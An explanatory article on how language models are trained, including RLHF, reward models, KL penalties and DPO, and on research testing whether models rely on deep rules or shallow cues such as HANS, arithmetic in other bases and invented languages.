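# Deep and shallow patterns in language models, and how RLHF changes what models do

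## How language models are trained and what RLHF adds

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. It writes an answer by picking one piece after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers first train these models on very large collections of text, then train them further to answer questions instead of continuing a document. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is part of this later training. Developers collect people's judgements about which answers are better and use them to change how often the model gives each kind of answer.

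One question about any such model is what it relies on when it answers correctly. Training leaves it with patterns, which are regularities in text or tasks that it uses to produce its outputs. Some patterns track what makes an answer right and keep working when circumstances change, while others track a cue that merely accompanied the right answer in training. A second question is how fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) changes how often the model produces each behaviour. A behaviour that fine-tuning instils is itself a pattern, so the first question applies to it too. For example, a chatbot that has learned to decline dangerous requests in English might not decline them in Welsh.

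### From tokens to whole answers

Language models process text as tokens, short units that are often a word or part of a word. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes these models as estimates of the probability distribution over sequences of tokens. During training, the model receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's numerical parameters to lower the penalty, and the process repeats over an enormous amount of text. The first stage of training alone used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens for the open model family described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

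Although the model predicts one token at a time, its predictions fix a probability for every complete answer. If x is the prompt and y is an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, then

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36. Since a special token marks the end of an answer, the probabilities of all complete answers add up to 1. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole answers to a given prompt, and the probability of a behaviour such as refusing or flattering is the total probability of all the answers that show it.

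An invented example makes this easier to handle. Suppose someone types "Why didn't my bread rise?" and the model can give only three answers:

- **A:** "Your yeast was probably dead."
- **B:** "Your yeast was probably dead. Stir some into warm water, and if it doesn't foam in ten minutes, buy more."
- **C:** "Great question! You're clearly a careful baker, and your yeast was probably dead."

The base model gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1. A real model spreads its probability over far more answers, but the arithmetic is the same.

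To produce an answer, a program samples, or draws at random, according to the probabilities. It can first sharpen or flatten the distribution using a setting called the temperature, T. To do this, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged.

| Answer | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
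| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The table treats each answer as a single choice. Real systems apply the temperature at every token, so the effect on whole answers is harder to work out, though it usually goes in the same direction.

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. In the example, greedy decoding gives A every time, so someone who saw only its output would not know that the model flatters the user in one answer out of ten. Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable complete answer. If one opening word has probability 0.55 and leads to three equally likely endings, each of those answers has a probability of about 0.18. If the only other opening word has probability 0.45 and one possible ending, that answer is the most probable, but greedy decoding never reaches it. Repeated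 sampling can find the answers that greedy decoding misses, but rare behaviours require more than a handful of samples, because ten draws from the example miss C about a third of the time.

### From base model to assistant

A model trained only to predict the next token is called a base model. It has learned a great deal about the world, but it continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web. Lambert also gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the start of a sentence about the president of the United States in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida,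 an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. SFT uses the same penalty as base-model training, but the text now consists of questions and good answers, with markers that show who is speaking. Developers count the penalty only on the answer's tokens, so the model learns to write replies and not users' questions.

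OpenAI's InstructGPT pipeline made RLHF famous. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started with the base model GPT-3, hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and judge answers, and used about 13,000 prompts for SFT. Later recipes use far more examples, mostly written by other models. Lambert puts the SFT stage of Tülu 3 at about a million examples.

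### Comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning

For RLHF, people only have to recognise a good answer, which is often easier than writing one, as they must for SFT. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for methods that combine collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the language model against that reward model.

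For InstructGPT, contractors saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Ouyang and colleagues then trained a reward model, a copy of a smaller SFT model altered so that it outputs a single number, the score r, for a prompt and an answer. The standard way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

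P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer scores 1 point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 points raises that to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The probabilities depend only on the difference between two scores, so a single score can't be interpreted by itself.

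The reward model imperfectly predicts the preferences of people who do not fully agree with one another. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of cases when tested on contractors whose rankings were left out of training. Other things that sway people's rankings, such as an answer's length or flattery, can also affect the reward model's score.

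The next step is reinforcement learning, for which Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 further prompts without human labels. The language model, starting from its SFT version, wrote an answer to each prompt, and the reward model scored it. The proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm then adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. While SFT trains the model to match someone else's text token by token, reinforcement learning uses scores for complete answers that the model wrote itself. It can therefore also reduce bad answers that the model tends to give.

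Left to itself, this process would chase the score wherever it led, including to nonsense that the reward model happens to rate highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With π for the model in training and π_SFT for its starting point, the quantity to maximise is the average, over prompts and over the model's own answers, of

r(x, y) − β × ln( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

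The number β sets the weight of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting version. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in ordinary next-token training, because reinforcement learning had lowered performance on several public language tests.

### KL divergence

Averaged over the model's own answers, the logarithm in that penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same answers,

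KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

where the sum runs over all answers. In words: draw an answer from P, ask how many times more likely P makes it than Q does, take the natural logarithm, and average over many draws. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose that fine-tuning changes the bread model from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) for A, B and C. The divergence of the tuned model from the base model is

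0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.09 − 0.11 + 0.55 ≈ 0.35 nats

Swapping the two models gives 0.30 nats, so the measure is not symmetric and the order needs stating every time. RLHF normally uses the order shown, with the tuned model first. Lambert notes that this direction penalises a model heavily for putting substantial probability where the starting model put little, and the sum bears him out: nearly all of the divergence comes from C, which used to be rare. If the starting model gave an answer no probability at all, any use of it would make the divergence infinite. Greedy decoding, meanwhile, shows no change whatever, because A is still the most probable answer. (The example measures from the base model for simplicity. In practice the reference is most often the SFT model.)

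### Other methods, and which one to credit

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of preference pairs as RLHF but dispenses with the separate reward model. For each pair with a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, it lowers the loss

−ln σ( β ln[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β ln[π(l)/π_ref(l)] )

where σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model and π_ref is the starting model. The loss falls when the tuned model raises w relative to l, compared with the starting model. Lambert describes DPO as solving the same optimisation problem with fewer moving parts. The practical difference is that DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of pairs, while RLHF scores answers that the model is producing at that moment. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, an Amazon training recipe, chose reinforcement learning over DPO for this reason.

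Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or by running code against tests. Such checks avoid a good deal of noise, but nobody can write one for a task like composing a condolence letter. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) justifies using no RLHF on the grounds that every prompt in the training set had an unambiguous automatic check, so there was no need for a reward model whose errors might outweigh the useful signal.

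Current models mix these methods. Olmo 3's main versions go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Rufus-Air has eight stages: SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding and instruction-following, then three stages of tool use, and finally RLHF, where a reward that is easy to game has the least time to do damage. This last stage is RLHF only in a loose sense, because Chang and colleagues used an existing open reward model and collected no new human judgements. According to Lambert's account of recipes in 2026, some developers also train several specialist models and then train one final model to match them all. The Kimi K3 recipe used nine specialists.

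Post-training causes the differences between a chatbot and its base model, but RLHF's share of them is unknown until someone compares the model at each stage. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but that figure includes the effect of SFT. They preferred its answers to those of an SFT model of the same size 73% of the time.

The Rufus-Air results are even harder to interpret. On a creative-writing test judged by another model, Amazon's RLHF stage raised the share of comparisons won from 38.6% for the checkpoint (saved copy) just before it to 53.0% for the finished model. The base model developer's own chatbot, built on the same base model, won 60.3%, so comparing only the two finished models could wrongly suggest that RLHF had hurt the writing. Other gains can't be traced to a single stage. On a test of instructions that carry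 over several turns of conversation, the score rose from 31.1 to 55.8 during instruction-following training and reached 65.8 in the finished model. Four stages lie between the last two scores, and Chang and colleagues report no scores on this test for the checkpoints in between.

Such comparisons need the intermediate checkpoints, which the companies behind the leading chatbots do not publish. Some downloadable models also lack them. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, a strong model from Alibaba, has no released base version. Researchers therefore rely on a few open families. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have separate checkpoints for SFT, DPO and the final model. *Coopshift* (2026) compares base, SFT and "aligned" versions of seven models. For at least four of them "aligned" means DPO, so those results are evidence about preference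 training and only indirectly about RLHF.

The effect of a training stage also depends on the stages before it. Chang and colleagues found that their instruction-following stage produced larger gains when it started from the checkpoint trained on reasoning than directly from SFT. A before-and-after comparison measures the effect of RLHF on one model, and the same procedure may have a larger or smaller effect on another.

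## What makes a pattern deep or shallow

Comparing checkpoints can show that a training stage made a model better at a task, but not whether the improvement will last when the questions change. That depends on which pattern the model learned. A change of conditions is a difference between the training inputs and later ones, such as longer numbers or another language. A pattern is deep if it survives the change because it tracks what makes the answer right, and shallow if it fails because it relies on a cue that accompanied the right answer in training. The same pattern can survive one change and fail under another, so it is deep or shallow only with respect to a particular change.

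### Regularities and their causes

An early version of this idea comes from a 2008 debate about how fast machines might improve, between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky called reasoning "surface" when it extends a regularity past a change in the causes that produced it. His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. He thought it reasonable to extend the trend from 2008 to 2015, when human engineers would still be designing the chips. But he objected to extending it past the point where much faster machine minds took over designing them, because the trend depended on how fast human engineers think.

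Adam Shimi's *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* (2021) collects Yudkowsky's remarks on the subject and adds a simpler example. A diner has enjoyed the same dish on twenty visits to a restaurant. If nothing in the kitchen has changed, the dish will probably be good next time too. But a diner who doesn't know why the dish is good doesn't know which changes matter, so a new cook or butcher might ruin it without warning.

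Shimi links this to the Lucas critique in economics. The Phillips curve, a trade-off between unemployment and inflation, held while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Federal Reserve gave that up to push unemployment lower, employers and workers came to expect inflation to continue, and the curve shifted.

Hanson thought the charge of surface reasoning was too easy to make. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008), he wrote that people can always dismiss a forecast based on similar past cases as mere surface similarity, yet most forecasts based on a problem's inner workings do no better. A reader of Shimi's post complained that Yudkowsky's side of such debates amounted to "Trust me." Both complaints are fair against anyone who calls an idea deep because it seems fundamental, but they are weaker against someone who names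 a change in advance and then checks whether the pattern survives it.

Shimi also separates deep knowledge, meaning human theories and ways of reasoning, from deep cognition, the deep patterns that Yudkowsky expects an advanced machine to have. His post covers only human knowledge because he didn't think he understood the link to machine cognition well enough to explain it, so applying the criterion to language models goes beyond his post. For a language model, the regularity is that some cue and the right answer tend to occur together, and the cause is whatever made them occur together in the training text. When that cause changes, a model that relies on the cue starts to make mistakes.

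### An argument about GPT-3

Yudkowsky himself used this vocabulary in late 2021, when he discussed GPT-3, the base model from which OpenAI built InstructGPT, in a written conversation with AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo asked how far GPT-3's "shallow pattern-memorisation" abilities counted as evidence against Yudkowsky's view of how AI would develop. Yudkowsky conceded that they were some evidence for a rival view, but he called the model's thinking "subhumanly shallow". He thought GPT-3 had read more widely than most people and could rearrange what it had read, but lacked the depth of even a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence.

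Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was far behind such a person in many ways, including most common-sense reasoning. He was much less confident that this was true for abstract scientific topics, and he expected GPT-4 to do better. He suggested giving people an economics textbook for a month, then asking them and GPT-3 what inflation is and whether printing money raises it. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 hadn't learned from textbooks, so it would be fairer to have people read a thousand online arguments about inflation and learn to imitate them. By contrast, he said, many people at the 10th percentile could learn to multiply numbers of up to six digits, which would put them well ahead of GPT-3.

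These tests change the conditions in different ways. Basic questions about inflation resemble a lot of text on the web, so a model can answer many of them by rearranging familiar sentences. Very few of the possible six-digit multiplications appear on the web, so a model has to calculate the answers. Ngo asked about a future model that could hold its own in an argument with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said this wouldn't require any ability to do science if the model had read its arguments elsewhere. Ngo thought requiring new arguments was a very high standard, since he wasn't sure most professors had produced one.

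Yudkowsky also took GPT-3's success as partly a sign that its task needed less depth than he had expected. That may be right, but if people judge a task's depth only after a machine has done it, their judgment can't be proved wrong. The exchange was about a model from 2020, whose failures at multiplication don't show what later models can do.

### Shortcut learning

Machine-learning researchers have a version of the distinction that is easier to test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. Developers usually make a standard test by setting aside a random part of their data. The test questions are new to the model, but any cue that worked in training works on them too.

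Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also bigger, so a network could get every picture right by using shape, position or the number of white pixels. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to random guessing once position no longer matched the category, so it had learned position. A convolutional network, which processes images differently, couldn't have relied on position, so the pattern a model learns depends on its design as well as its data.

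Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the correct rule. As Geirhos and colleagues put it, the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". People who say that a pattern tracks what makes an answer right are relying on a view of what the task is, and they need to state that view.

The same problem occurred in a real system that learned to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. Testing it on more patients from the original hospitals would not have revealed the fault.

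### The HANS test

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were judging entailment by the words the two sentences shared. They looked for three such cues in MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, and counted how often each cue led to the right answer.

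| Cue for answering "entailment" | Example where the cue misleads | Supporting pairs in MNLI | Contradicting pairs in MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: all the words of the hypothesis are in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
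| Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

(The lexical overlap count includes the subsequence pairs, and both counts include the constituent pairs.) Even the contradicting pairs did little to discourage models from relying on the cues. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn to answer "contradiction" for those pairs and still rely on overlap for the rest.

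McCoy and colleagues then built a test called HANS. For each cue, they wrote five sentence templates where the cue leads to the right answer and five where it leads to the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that made sense in either order, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just for being absurd. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so a model was unlikely to fail because it didn't know a verb.

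Four models trained on MNLI all scored well on MNLI's own test, with BERT, the strongest, at about 84%. On HANS, they nearly always answered "entailment", so their scores were almost perfect where that was correct and mostly below 10% where it wasn't. Guessing would have scored 50%. BERT got none of the pairs right that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Earlier work had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so it probably had the information it needed but had not learned to use it for inference.

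McCoy and colleagues also retrained the models with 30,000 extra pairs built like those in HANS. Most then did very well on HANS, so the original training data accounted for much of the problem. To see whether the models had merely learned the templates, they left some kinds of sentence out of the extra data and tested the models on those. BERT transferred what it had learned to some of them. But when the only passive sentences in the extra data were ones that didn't entail their hypotheses, BERT got 0% on passives that did, probably because it had replaced one shallow pattern with another.

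BERT's original result has held up. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model with ordinary training scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the misleading lexical-overlap pairs, though the HANS score varied widely. Larger models do better, but unevenly. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested chatbots on HANS pairs without special training. GPT-4 got 100% of the misleading lexical-overlap pairs, 73.5% of the subsequence pairs and 80% of the constituent pairs, while LLaMA2-Chat-13B, a much smaller model, got 42.2%, 6.0% and 0.8%. HANS had been public for five years, so some models' training data may have included its sentences. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), three large models kept 36% to 56% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI without the nouns, so newer models may still use other cues.

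### Three ways to add

Two-digit addition makes it easier to see how different patterns can hide behind the same answers. Suppose that a model has learned to add in one of three ways:

- **A stored table.** The model has memorised the answer to every training question, with the two numbers in the order in which they appeared.
- **Rules of thumb.** The model rounds each number to the nearest ten (with 5 rounding up) and adds the results to get an estimate. It works out the answer's last digit from the last digits of the two numbers, then picks the number nearest the estimate that ends in that digit. If two are equally near, it picks the smaller.
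- **Carrying.** The model adds the last digits, carries 1 if they make ten or more, then adds the tens and whatever it carried.

For 19 + 58, the rules of thumb give an estimate of 20 + 60 = 80 and a last digit of 7. The nearest number to 80 that ends in 7 is 77, which is correct. The first four questions below come from training, and the last two are new.

| Question | Stored table | Rules of thumb | Carrying |
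|---|---|---|---|
| 38 + 41 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| 52 + 31 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| 19 + 58 | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| 63 + 29 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 31 + 52 | no entry | 83 | 83 |
| 38 + 46 | no entry | 94 | 84 |

Reversing a training question, as in 31 + 52, separates the stored table from the other two methods, but it can't separate the rules of thumb from carrying because both get it right. Separating those two takes a question like 38 + 46, where both numbers round up and the estimate is 6 too high. A carry alone isn't enough, since 19 + 58 and 63 + 29 both have one and don't separate them.

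The rules of thumb give the right answer for 6,075 of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, which is exactly three quarters. If the training questions were a random sample of all the pairs, the rules would fail on about one in four, and training would tend to push the model towards something better. If the questions all came from the pairs where the rules work, the rules would never fail in training or on a test made from the same pairs, however many questions it had. MNLI was close to this second case, because only about one in nine of its lexical-overlap pairs contradicted the cue.

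Carrying works for any new pair of two-digit numbers, but it can fail under other changes. A model that has learned to carry across exactly two columns will fail on 238 + 146. In base eight, where the digits run from 0 to 7, 27 + 35 is 64, but a model that still carries at ten will answer 62. Carrying at ten worked in training because every training question was in base ten. Carrying at ten is therefore deep relative to new pairs of numbers but shallow relative to a change of base.

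### Objections to the distinction

One objection is that enough shallow rules might add up to a deep one, and for two-digit addition they can. A table of all 8,100 answers is always right, so no two-digit question can distinguish it from carrying. Carrying also relies on a hundred memorised sums of single digits. So a pattern isn't shallow just because its parts are simple or memorised.

The difference reappears when the range of questions grows. A complete addition table for three-digit numbers needs 810,000 entries and one for six-digit numbers needs 810 billion, while carrying needs the same hundred sums and one more step for each extra column. For open-ended tasks such as science, nobody can list all the questions in advance, so nobody knows how far a collection of shallow rules could go. In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he couldn't rule out a system that did science by having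 "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute", though it would surprise him. He also raised the possibility of a model learning many shallow things that together amounted to something deep. In either case, we would still have to change the conditions and see whether the system kept working to find out how deep it was.

People use shallow rules too. Some readers of the sentence "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" say afterwards that Jerry played the violin, although the sentence doesn't say so. McCoy and colleagues gave part of HANS to 95 online workers, who averaged 76%, well below the 92% that an earlier study had found for similar workers on MNLI. This is a good reason not to conclude that a system has no understanding just because it sometimes takes a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a machine with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain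 its performance, but they add that neural networks can acquire such abilities.

The online workers' mistakes followed a different pattern from the models'. The workers were right about as often when the answer was "entailment" (75%) as when it wasn't (77%), whereas the models were almost always right in one case and almost always wrong in the other. Three linguists who didn't know the test averaged 97%. When people do rely on a shallow pattern, it fails them in the same way it fails models. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a student who learns a history book by rote and does better on a multiple-choice exam than a classmate who has tried to understand it. Students who study by rote typically do badly when the exam asks for essays.

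## Testing depth by changing the task

Researchers have tested real models on arithmetic in other bases, where a model that always carries at ten fails. In most behavioural tests of depth, as in this one, researchers take a task that a model does well, change a familiar detail while keeping the underlying rule, and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. Some tests instead keep the familiar surface and change the right answer, as HANS did by rearranging a sentence's words to change its meaning.

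Only some questions can show whether a model is using a general rule or a familiar habit, as with the three ways to add. In base nine, 23 + 41 can't, because the answer is 64, just as in base ten. The researcher also needs a control, usually a much easier question that depends on the same change. Without one, a low score could mean either that the model didn't take the words "base nine" into account or that it couldn't do the sum.

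### Arithmetic in another base

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built familiar and altered versions of 11 tasks and gave them to four models. For arithmetic, they used 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases. Their control asked for the next whole number after a given one, so a model had to know, for instance, that 20 comes after 18 in base nine. These are the results for GPT-4, with a prompt that told it to think step by step on the additions:

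| Base | Control | Additions | Additions after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 failed one in ten control questions in base nine, so confusion about the base probably explains only a small part of its 60-point drop. An early version of Claude got 0.9% of the base-nine additions right, but this result is harder to judge because it also failed more than half of the control questions.

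GPT-4 did better at addition in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to ten. Bases 8 and 16 appear more often in text because programmers often use them. A model that had learned addition as a fully general procedure shouldn't have been so sensitive to how often a base appears in text.

Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's base-nine score from 38.6% to 88.4%, so the model could do most of these sums when given examples. Its base-eight score was 82.3% without the instruction to think step by step, 22 points higher than with it. A single score on an altered task therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

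Wu and colleagues also lengthened the numbers from two digits to four, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base ten and from 74.0% to 9.1% in base sixteen. They saw the slower decline in base ten as a sign of memorisation, since recalling an answer shouldn't get much harder as the numbers grow. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised the answers to most of them. It may instead have learned a method for base ten and carried it out more reliably because it had seen base ten so often.

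Chess gave a clearer result. The models had to classify four-move openings as legal or illegal, first on an ordinary board and then with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 always gave the correct starting squares for the swapped pieces, but its accuracy at judging legality fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing would have scored 50%.

Wu and colleagues point out that the altered versions might simply be harder. Base eleven has an extra digit, and sums in base nine tend to have more digits. They expected that people could cope given enough time, but didn't test anyone.

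Newer models do much better at arithmetic, though the evidence on other bases is mixed. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. The models had 32 attempts at each problem, and the problems used numbers of one to ten digits. Every model solved every base-ten addition at least once. In base seven, with the carrying rule stated in the prompt, the models left an average of 40% of the multiplications unsolved.

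Those two figures differ in both the base and the operation, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the base. Liu and colleagues were studying repeated attempts rather than depth, and they didn't include a comprehension check. They also limited each response to 10,240 tokens. Attempts at base-seven multiplication used 7,391 tokens on average, so the limit probably ended many of them before the model reached an answer.

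Their results do show that a single attempt can understate a model's ability. The smallest model got only 8% of the three-digit base-seven additions right on its first attempt, but it solved 98% of them at least once in 32 attempts. It could evidently do these sums, but not reliably. The same model never succeeded on base-seven multiplications of seven or more digits.

### Answers that are unlikely as text

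Another kind of test keeps the instructions the same and changes how probable the right answer is as a piece of text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) expected that, because language models learn by predicting the next word, probability would affect their answers even on tasks where it shouldn't matter. On these tasks, each question has only one correct answer.

When asked to reverse a list of words, GPT-4 got 97% of the lists right if the reversed words formed a likely sentence and 53% if they didn't. When asked to decode a simple cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet, it scored 51% if the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% if it wasn't. Each task's rule was the same in both cases, so a misunderstanding of the instructions can't explain the difference.

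McCoy and colleagues also compared common and rare versions of the same task. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over 100 times more common on the internet than ciphers that shift by 12, though neither is harder to apply. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-letter cipher, but when the same sentence was in the 12-letter cipher, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

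In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a different kind of training would remove these effects. They studied OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, o1, and found that some of the effects disappeared. On the original questions, o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of each task. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

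Equal scores can also hide a difference if the questions are too easy. The researchers had asked o1 to sort words into alphabetical order and into reverse alphabetical order, which is rarer. They made this harder by choosing words that all began with "i", so that the model had to compare later letters. o1 was then substantially more accurate in alphabetical order than in reverse.

McCoy and colleagues also measured difficulty by the number of tokens o1 used in its hidden reasoning. The model could form acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. In three of the five pairs of tasks, however, both versions took almost the same number of tokens. Where the counts differ, the difference suggests that the model can handle the unfamiliar version but needs more reasoning to do so.

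### School mathematics with a stray detail

Another problem with mathematics questions is that models may have seen them before. GSM8K, a popular set of school-level word problems, has been public since 2021. If test questions or their answers get into the training data, which researchers call contamination, a model can score well by recalling them.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, then filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, but GPT-4o hardly changed. Small drops are also hard to interpret. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions will typically vary by about two points through luck alone.

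The drops were much larger when the researchers added a clause that didn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, since the smaller kiwis still count, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Accuracy fell by 17.5 percentage points for an early version of o1, by about 32 for GPT-4o and by more than 65 for the worst-affected model.

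Changing the numbers tests whether a model has memorised the answer, while adding an irrelevant clause tests whether it relies on the habit of using every number in a question, which usually works in school mathematics. Many children have the same habit, so it is hard to tell how unusual the models' mistakes were without comparable results from people. The figures also come from 2024 models and don't show how current ones would do.

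### Languages that nobody speaks

A model has less to recall when it is tested on a language invented for the test. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described the rules of several invented languages to GPT-4o, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and a base version of Llama 3, without giving examples of correct output. They wanted to test a strong version of the well-known description of language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch together likely sequences of words. In the strong version, superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, explain everything a model does.

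One of their tests used pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as "qw". They asked each model for a story in three ways:

- **An ordinary story.** The prompt didn't mention the rare pairs.
- **An ordinary story with the pairs listed.** The prompt contained the list but still asked for normal English.
- **A story in a new language.** The prompt contained the same list and described the pairs as the building blocks of the language.

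The middle version is the control, because a model might use unusual letters just because it has recently read them. In a typical GPT-4o story, the listed pairs made up 0% of the letter pairs when the prompt didn't include the list, 0.2% when it did, and 57% when it also told the model to use them. The base version of Llama didn't pass this test, because its stories in the new language were not reliably different from the ones it wrote when the prompt only listed the pairs. A copying error made the control prompts vary less than planned, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as GPT-4o's.

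The translation tests were harder. In one, the ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language and the future tense in the second, so a model that copies the ending gets the tense wrong. The hardest test had about 17 such rules, and the correct translation shared no characters with the prompt. Zimmerman and colleagues scored each answer by how closely it matched the correct translation, with 1 as a perfect match. Qwen3 typically scored 0.65 when it could write out its working first, and occasionally got the translation exactly right. No other model typically scored above 0.06, and neither did Qwen3 when it had to answer without working.

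To check for contamination, the researchers searched eight large training collections for 19 pieces of text from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They couldn't search all the training data for GPT-4o and Qwen3, because the developers haven't published it. Even so, it is hard to see how a model could produce an exact translation under 17 unusual rules from word associations alone. A few clear successes are enough to refute the strong claim, so the result is good evidence against it. The result is much weaker evidence that models follow new rules dependably, since most models failed the hardest test.

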